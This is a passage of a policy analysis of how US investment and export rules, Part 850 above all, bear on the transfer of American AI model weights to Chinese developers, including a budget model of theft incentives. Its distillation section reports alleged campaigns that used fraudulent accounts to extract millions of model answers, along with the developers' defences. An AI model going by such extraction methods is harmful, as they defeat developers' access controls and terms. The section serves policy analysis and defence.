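In a joint venture, the American company shares control with a Chinese partner, which may have its own uses for the venture's technical knowledge. The clearest precedent is the American chip designer AMD, which formed joint ventures with a Chinese partner in 2016 and agreed to license processor designs to them for $293 million. Chinese processors based on AMD's designs went on sale within a few years. In 2019 the Commerce Department added the partner and the ventures to its Entity List, which cut them off from further American technology, but the ventures kept the designs they already had. No joint venture is publicly known to have received the weights of a leading American model.

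Suppose the San Francisco developer and the Beijing developer form a joint venture in Singapore to adapt the American model for Chinese hospitals. The rule would bar the San Francisco developer from joining, wherever the venture was located, because the venture would modify a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and sell the result.

The result would be the same if the American company contributed its weights instead of cash and received, say, half of the venture's shares in return, because Part 850 covers entering a joint venture whatever each partner contributes. The rule comes closest to protecting weights directly in this case, because handing them over would be the prohibited investment.

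US companies could avoid the rule by licensing a model to a Chinese operator, which would then hold the weights, because the final rule covers only transfers that come with an investment. Microsoft and Amazon already have a similar arrangement for cloud computing in China, where Chinese companies operate the services under agreements with them.

Few companies seem likely to try this with a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies outside China that are more than 50% Chinese-owned. Chinese regulators also control which models companies can offer to the public. When Apple wanted AI features for iPhones in China, it turned to Alibaba's models. The outbound rule would matter more for a smaller American developer that needs money or customers badly enough to accept a Chinese partner.

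The 2026 proposal would close some of these gaps. With a flat ban, the San Francisco developer couldn't open the laboratories in the third and fourth rows of the table, because both would develop AI systems of their own. The laboratory that runs an unmodified model might still be allowed, depending on what "develops" means in the final rule. A licence without an investment would still generally be allowed.

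### Licensing and hosting

An American developer's weights can also leak through a customer or cloud provider that holds them legitimately. Developers' weights have leaked in similar ways at least twice. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a version of an unreleased model from Mistral, a French developer, appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

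After Meta's and Mistral's weights leaked, anyone in China could download them. Neither leak required a sophisticated attack, and stronger security at either company wouldn't have stopped someone who already had a copy. A contract can specify where the customer may store the weights and who may use them, but once the weights are public, the developer can at best claim damages.

Part 850 would apply only if the arrangement included something like shares in a covered Chinese company. Export controls are a more natural way to restrict a transfer of weights, and for a few months it looked as if the United States would use them.

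### Export controls on weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a control on model weights on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip exports to most of the world. According to the BIS abstract, the control covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose owners keep the weights private. An American company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for some close allies.

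The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the investment ban in Part 850. The San Francisco developer's model, at 5 × 10^25, would have been below the control's threshold. Grok 3 would have been at about three and a half times that threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate.

The control on model weights never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, stayed on the control list until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this history.

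Without its own entry, a file of weights is probably subject only to general export restrictions. The San Francisco developer would still need a licence to send it to a company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, or to send it for certain military, intelligence and weapons uses. It could probably send the same file without a licence to an unlisted Chinese company for other uses.

Removing the entry may also have weakened CFIUS slightly. Its power to review small stakes in a business depends partly on whether the business deals in critical technologies, a category that mostly follows the export control lists. So for CFIUS to review a small stake in a developer whose most valuable asset is its weights, the developer might now have to qualify on some other basis, such as the personal data it holds. CFIUS can still review purchases that give a foreigner control.

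### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that removed the weights entry is mainly about chips. Chinese companies that can't import the best American chips have been renting them in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to address remote access to advanced chips and servers, so that companies can't use it to avoid the restrictions on shipping them.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At the speed assumed in earlier examples,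 760 chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a large model on rented chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's text states this as its aim. The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for some American-owned buyers. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

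The rule doesn't restrict sending weights to China or require anyone to protect them. It could make stolen weights less useful, because a thief would find it harder to rent chips to run them. But running a model takes much less computing power than training it. With 760 chips, the Beijing developer could run 47 copies of the 300-billion-weight model from the earlier example and serve about 3,000 users at once without exceeding the threshold.

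The rule also doesn't generally stop Chinese customers from using an American model over the internet. BIS has long held that hosting software on an American server for foreigners to use isn't an export, as long as they can't download it and receive no code or controlled technology. BIS's new interim final rule narrows this exemption but doesn't remove it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The leading developers block Chinese customers mainly because of their own policies.

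BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. So within a month, Treasury proposed banning nearly all private American investment in Chinese AI developers and helped abolish the only export control written specifically for American weights. Abolishing the control changed little because it had never been enforced, but the decision suggests that the administration considers money and chips more urgent problems than the transfer of weights.

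### Orders from the Chinese government

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. If the San Francisco developer kept a copy of its weights in Shanghai, the authorities could try to use this law to make the subsidiary or its employees hand them over, and the company might not be allowed to tell anyone.

Beijing is not publicly known to have demanded an American developer's weights, perhaps because the leading American developers don't appear to keep any in China. Beijing showed in the Manus case that it will give orders even to a company that has moved most of its business abroad.

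Part 850 doesn't regulate such an order. The rule helps only if it stopped the American company from opening the laboratory in the first place, but the company could still open one that ran an unmodified model. The most reliable protection is to keep the weights out of China, a decision that current American law mostly leaves to the developer.

### Open release

Some American developers publish their weights, so a Chinese company can simply download them. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that in China.

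Part 850 doesn't apply to publishing a model, and export controls generally exempt published material. The January 2025 control on model weights covered only closed models, so it wouldn't have changed this. The decision to publish is almost entirely the developer's.

### Distillation: copying abilities without the file

The largest documented transfer of AI capabilities from American to Chinese developers in 2026 involved a model's answers, not its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model, Claude. It said they had used the answers to improve their own models, against Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on Chinese users.

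AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures of more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) to the list. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and named DeepSeek's V3 and R1 among the models that had benefited. In October, Anthropic attributed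 campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

These numbers show that distillation was widespread but not how much it helped. A few billion tokens is a tiny fraction of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, but in the later stages of training, answers from a strong model are far more useful than ordinary text. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had passed much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using about 800,000 examples. Compared with that total, MiniMax allegedly collected 16 times as many exchanges from Claude, and DeepSeek less than a fifth as many. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the published figures are too limited to establish that.

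*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government responded by threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. It is also debatable whether this is theft. Developers routinely distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) treated the dispute in February as being about where theft ends and standard practice begins. Some critics added that American developers had trained their models on other people's work without permission. The fake accounts are harder to defend, since a company that thought it was entitled to the answers wouldn't need to hide.

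The American government has done little to punish distillation. It nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List for contributing to China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping (Collins 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). By mid-October it hadn't listed any company for distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

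Developers therefore have to do most of the defending themselves. Zhou reports that in October, to make distillation harder, Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation and separated its models from one another more strictly. Martindale points out that a developer may be able to stop direct attacks but has more trouble when somebody buys conversations from third parties.

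Part 850 doesn't prohibit distillation, because training a model on answers from another model, such as Claude, isn't an investment. The rule matters only afterwards, when an investor has to add the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to train the new one.

### The routes compared

| Route | Public case | Does Part 850 apply? | Other laws and measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | None known for a leading US model's weights; a hacker took design details from OpenAI in 2023 | No | Computer-crime and trade-secret law; the developer's security |
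| Insider | Ding took Google's infrastructure designs, not weights | Not to the theft; it may apply to investments in the insider's company | Trade-secret law; sanctions under the 2023 Act |
| Stake in a US developer | None known for weights; CFIUS forced a Saudi-backed fund out of a chip start-up | No | CFIUS |
| Joint venture or laboratory in China | None known for weights; AMD licensed chip designs to joint ventures | Yes, if the business will do listed work | Entity List and other general export restrictions |
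| Licensing or hosting | Leaks of LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024 | Generally not, unless there is also an investment | Contracts; general export restrictions |
| Order from the Chinese government | None known | Not to the order; it may stop the company from opening the laboratory | The developer's choice to keep weights out of China |
| Open release | Researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted a Llama model | No | The developer's choice not to publish |
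| Distillation, which copies abilities but not weights | Accusations by Anthropic, OpenAI and US agencies | No, though the teacher's compute may count later | Terms of service; technical defences |

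## Indirect effects on theft, on shared investors and on what the government learns

Part 850 directly keeps weights out of China only when it stops an American company from opening a laboratory there or joining a venture with a Chinese partner. It might also affect theft indirectly, because it changes how much money Chinese developers have, who owns shares in them and what the US government knows about them. Some of these effects would make American weights safer and others less safe.

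### Whether a poorer rival gains less from stolen weights

Weights are worth little to a company that can't afford to run them. Running a large model takes chips, and serving many customers also takes engineers. If the rule makes the Beijing developer poorer, it can do less with a copy of the San Francisco developer's model and has less reason to steal one.

This argument is fair for a thief that wants to sell the model to the public, but it fails for one that wants the model for its own use. The 300-billion-weight model from the earlier examples can serve 64 users at once on 16 chips, which cost about $280,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour each. Ten copies could serve 640 automated agents for $2.8 million a year. Some of the uses that worry Treasury most, such as cyberattacks and weapons design, might need no more than that. A leading developer could still afford them after any plausible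 loss of American investment.

### Whether a poorer rival has more reason to copy

The opposite argument is that a company with less money is more tempted to copy, because copying is cheaper than training. The San Francisco developer's model took about $70 million of chip time to train, at the prices used earlier, and far more with salaries and failed experiments. Distillation costs far less. Anthropic says three Chinese developers took roughly 16 million answers from Claude. If those answers averaged 2,000 tokens each and cost $15 per million tokens, the total would be about $480,000.

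But the companies that American agencies accuse of distillation have plenty of money. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, both have billions of dollars to spend. Even a rich company may copy to save money, or because it is behind and wants to catch up quickly.

A company that is short of money can also look for cheaper methods of its own. On 23 November Z.AI (Zhipu) released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others three or four times that size, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No Chinese developer is publicly known to have stolen weights after losing American funding.

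### A budget model

A simple calculation shows when each argument wins. Suppose a developer wants a model as good as the San Francisco developer's private one. Its budget for the year is B. Training such a model would cost T, including staff and failed experiments, and running it for customers would cost R. The expected cost of obtaining a copy is X. The developer can afford to train and run its own model if

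B ≥ T + R,

and it can afford to steal and run one if

B ≥ X + R.

Suppose each attempt at theft costs c and succeeds with probability s. There is also a probability q that someone catches the developer, which would cost it L in sanctions and lost business. On average it takes 1/s attempts to get one copy, so

X = (c + qL) / s.

The following numbers are illustrative. Let T be $300 million and R be $100 million. Each attempt costs $10 million, has a one-in-four chance of success, and carries a 10% chance of a $100 million penalty. X is then (10 + 10) / 0.25, or $80 million, so stealing and running the model costs $180 million, compared with $400 million for training and running one.

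(An R of $100 million pays for about 5,700 chips for a year at $2 an hour. Nvidia's newer and much faster B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times, and at that price the same money pays for about 1,600.)

Finally, suppose that having the model in service is worth $600 million to the developer. If it can't afford to train one that good, it can spend $100 million to train and run a smaller model worth $200 million. The "pull" of theft is the developer's gain from stealing minus its gain from the best lawful choice.

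| Budget | Best lawful choice | Lawful gain | Gain from stealing | Pull of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Train an equally good model | $200 million | $420 million | $220 million |
| $350 million | Train a smaller model | $100 million | $420 million | $320 million |
| $150 million | Train a smaller model | $100 million | Can't afford it | None |

Cutting the developer's budget from $500 million to $450 million doesn't change its incentive to steal a model. Cutting it to $350 million raises that incentive by $100 million, because the developer can no longer train an equally good model but can still afford to steal one. Cutting it further, to $150 million, removes the incentive because the developer can't pay for both the theft and the chips.

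Losing American investors therefore matters only to a company near one of the thresholds. If American money was 10% of the budget, losing it makes theft more attractive to a company with a budget of $400 million to $444 million, and makes theft unaffordable for one with $180 million to $200 million. DeepSeek's budget is far above both ranges, and a start-up with $3 million for computing is far below them. The 2026 proposal would mostly extend the ban to companies like that start-up. They could still afford distillation, so the second argument is stronger for distillation than for stolen weights.

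The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the developer can't borrow. If the developer could borrow freely against an AI model worth $600 million, the size of its budget would hardly matter. The model also treats theft as a purely financial decision, but many companies presumably wouldn't steal at any of these prices.

### Security, chips and state-backed thieves

Better security weakens the incentive for theft more reliably than a smaller budget does. If the San Francisco developer improved its defences so that an attempt succeeded one time in 20 instead of one in four, X would rise from $80 million to $400 million. Stealing and running the model would then cost $500 million, more than training one. A developer with $500 million would gain more by training its own, and one with $350 million couldn't afford the theft. The incentive to steal would disappear at every budget in the table,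 whereas a loss of capital only moves some companies from one row to another.

Recent reports from China suggest that technical defences also work against distillation. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but has not, and one of The Business Times' anonymous sources attributes the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise attributes the firms' difficulties to limits on chips and on the use of American models. Neither report attributes them to a shortage of American investors.

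Chip controls, like capital limits, could also strengthen the pull toward theft, though. If they raised the cost of training from $300 million to $500 million and left other costs unchanged, even the developer with $500 million couldn't train an equally good model and run it. Its pull toward theft would rise from $220 million to $320 million. In practice, scarce chips would also make a stolen model more expensive to run, which would weaken that pull.

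None of this applies to a thief backed by a government. If Chinese intelligence stole the weights and gave them to the Beijing developer, the developer would pay only to run them. With a budget of $150 million, it would gain $500 million by using the stolen model, compared with $100 million by training its own. The Chinese government hardly depends on American investors, and it could pay for the chips too. Capital limits are therefore weakest against state-backed thieves, who are also the attackers American developers find hardest to stop.

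### Investors with stakes on both sides

An investor with stakes in both the San Francisco developer and the Beijing developer might pass information from one to the other, on purpose or by talking too freely. If the rule keeps Americans from investing in Chinese developers, fewer people will be in that position.

One such investor is General Atlantic, an American investment firm that held shares in a leading American developer, Anthropic, and a leading Chinese one, ByteDance, at the same time. It was among the significant investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, according to Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025). Its chief executive, William Ford, was on ByteDance's board in March 2025, according to Osawa and Huang of The Information. The firm still owned ByteDance shares in February 2026, when it was selling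 a stake at a price that valued the company at $550 billion (The Standard's *ByteDance valued at 550 billion in proposed share sale by General Atlantic*). Part 850 allowed General Atlantic to hold both stakes because it had invested in ByteDance before the rule took effect, and the rule doesn't make investors sell older stakes.

The American investment firm Coatue comes close. Its founder, Philippe Laffont, left ByteDance's board in 2024, and Coatue was reportedly trying to sell some of its ByteDance shares (Feng, in *TikTok owner ByteDance loses Coatue’s Laffont on board, welcomes French entrepreneur Niel*). Coatue first invested in Anthropic in 2025, after Laffont had left the board, and by February 2026 it was leading a $30 billion round with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund (Anthropic, 2026).

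Many of the other shared investors aren't American, so the rule doesn't apply to them. GIC and the British firm Baillie Gifford both invested in Anthropic, and both reportedly bought shares in MiniMax when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 (The Edge Singapore). Abu Dhabi has invested in both companies through separate state investors. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority backed MiniMax's listing, according to *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (The Star, 2026), and MGX co-led Anthropic's February round. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticises Anthropic as inconsistent for warning about authoritarian governments while one of them owns part of the company, but it doesn't suggest that Abu Dhabi can access the weights.

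On 23 February, less than two weeks after announcing the round that GIC led, Anthropic accused MiniMax of distilling Claude. GIC and Baillie Gifford apparently held shares in both companies at the time. Nobody has suggested that either investor was involved in the copying, which by Anthropic's account required only fake customer accounts.

A shared investor may well prefer that nobody copies the American model. MiniMax's share sale raised $619 million, about 2% of what Anthropic raised in the February round alone. An investor with money in both companies would probably lose far more from a leak at Anthropic than it gained from MiniMax's progress.

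A shareholder doesn't normally get the weights, but a director may learn things that would help a thief, such as which cloud company hosts the model, what recent security tests found, or which senior engineers are unhappy. Few investors get a seat on the board. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists Anthropic's main backers and describes only one, the American venture firm Spark Capital, as having board representation.

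Developers are also used to sharing investors with their competitors. Venture firms used to avoid backing rivals, but at least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a PitchBook count cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic therefore already has to assume that what it tells investors could reach OpenAI, and any precautions it takes would also limit what reaches Beijing.

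The cloud companies are a more serious case, because they own shares and run the models. KSL puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $13 billion or more and Google's commitment at up to $40 billion. If either wanted to form a joint venture with the Beijing developer to train large models, Part 850 would block the venture, which would keep the Chinese partner from working closely with a company that holds Claude's weights. Neither company is publicly known to have planned such a venture.

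Ordinary investor overlap is about to become much more common. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, at a valuation of just under $1.8 trillion (CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026)). Any pension fund can now own shares in both Anthropic and Alibaba, and neither company will give it information that isn't public.

### What the notices reveal

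Notices under Part 850 show the government which Americans fund which Chinese developers, and who runs those developers.

The Ding case shows how this could help. By early 2023, Ding was running Zhisuan while still working for Google. If Part 850 had existed and an American fund had made a reportable investment in Zhisuan that year, its notice would have named a Google engineer as the chief executive of a Chinese AI company. An official who spotted this and called Google might have exposed Ding before he resigned, though probably too late to prevent the first copies.

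That would have required a filing, but Zhisuan's known backer, MiraclePlus, is Chinese and wouldn't have made one. Someone in Washington would also have had to check the names against the staff of American developers, and Treasury hasn't said that it does this.

A flat ban on AI deals would end most of the lawful ones, along with the notices investors file about them. The Treasury Department has received about 57 notices a year so far. It hasn't published the share that concern AI, but if it is half, Treasury would lose about 29 notices a year. It would presumably still hear from investors who discovered after closing that a deal was covered. Treasury also says that many other investors and their lawyers have contacted it, so it has sources besides the notices.

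Rhodium Group had expected Treasury at first to require reporting of biotechnology investments, to learn about the risks, and to ban at most a few narrow types. Treasury instead proposed broad bans immediately. It evidently values stopping the deals more than learning about them.

Losing the notices would do little harm to weight security. DeepSeek's recent funding rounds had no known American investors, so they would have produced no notices, and the form has no question about where a company got its model. Company registers and commercial databases also list many of the same shareholders.

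Investors may know more than they put in their notices. An American director at the Beijing developer might notice that its model had suddenly become much better than its chips and staff could explain. If Americans can't invest, nobody in that position has a reason to tell Washington. This is a reasonable objection to a flat ban, though it assumes an investor would report a company whose shares it owned.

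### Fewer ties, and less to lose

The trade-secrets law that the State Department used against Zhisuan lets the US government stop Americans from buying significant stakes in a company. A Chinese developer with American shareholders therefore has something to lose if it is caught stealing, but the threat is weak against a private company in which Americans already can't invest.

In the budget model, this lowers L. If losing American investors made up $40 million of the $100 million penalty, a ban that had already removed them would cut L to $60 million. X would fall from $80 million to $64 million, making theft 20% cheaper. The real effect is probably smaller, because the US government can also cut off a company's chips, bank accounts and foreign customers, and a listed developer such as MiniMax would still have American shareholders to lose.

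The rule also affects where founders settle. Manus moved to Singapore after taking American money, and other Chinese founders might also move to attract American funds. If they take their engineers with them, China loses talent. The proposed control test would make such a move less useful, so more founders might stay in China. Where they settle matters for the wider rivalry, but it doesn't make the San Francisco developer's weights easier or harder to steal.

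The same is true of most lost business. Rhodium Group says Treasury worries that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese biotechnology research that European companies could still buy. The same could happen in AI if European funds bought the stakes that Americans had to refuse. Americans would lose the profits and contacts, and the model weights stored in California would be no safer.

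### Beijing's own controls

China has also been restricting these ties. By June 2026 Beijing had told leading AI start-ups, including Moonshot and StepFun, to reject American capital, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. If they obey, Part 850 doesn't reduce their funding, because they couldn't have accepted American money anyway. The arguments about a poorer rival then hardly apply to them, and an American investor couldn't get a new stake in them even if Treasury abandoned the rule.

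Beijing has also expanded travel restrictions on top AI researchers at private companies. Its rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 June, let officials review overseas deals on national security grounds. They also cover sending technical experts abroad and running training programmes there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). In this respect, China's rules go further than the American one. A partner at the New York fund may teach the Beijing developer's staff for free without breaking Part 850, but a Chinese engineer could need official approval to teach a restricted technology abroad.

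Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told China Money Network that the rules mainly target Chinese companies and investors. James Zimmerman, chair of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it was too early to expect a major change in American companies' relations with Chinese partners.

In July, Chinese officials discussed tighter limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026)). The draft export controls that Beijing published in October cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. They are milder than the July discussions suggested, because foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and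 programming interfaces. The draft would restrict transferring the technology or deploying it on servers abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing published the draft days before Treasury's proposal of 22 October, so it wasn't a response to that proposal.

These controls protect Chinese technology, and almost none of them affects the security of American weights. A possible exception is that they could make theft harder to detect if they stopped Chinese developers from publishing their weights. An American developer can compare published weights with its own, and a lightly modified copy would match very closely. If a model is available only as an online service, outsiders can study its answers but not its weights. Little evidence would be lost, because a thief would have good reason not to publish stolen weights. The loss is also hypothetical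 for now, since DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to keep releasing their models openly.
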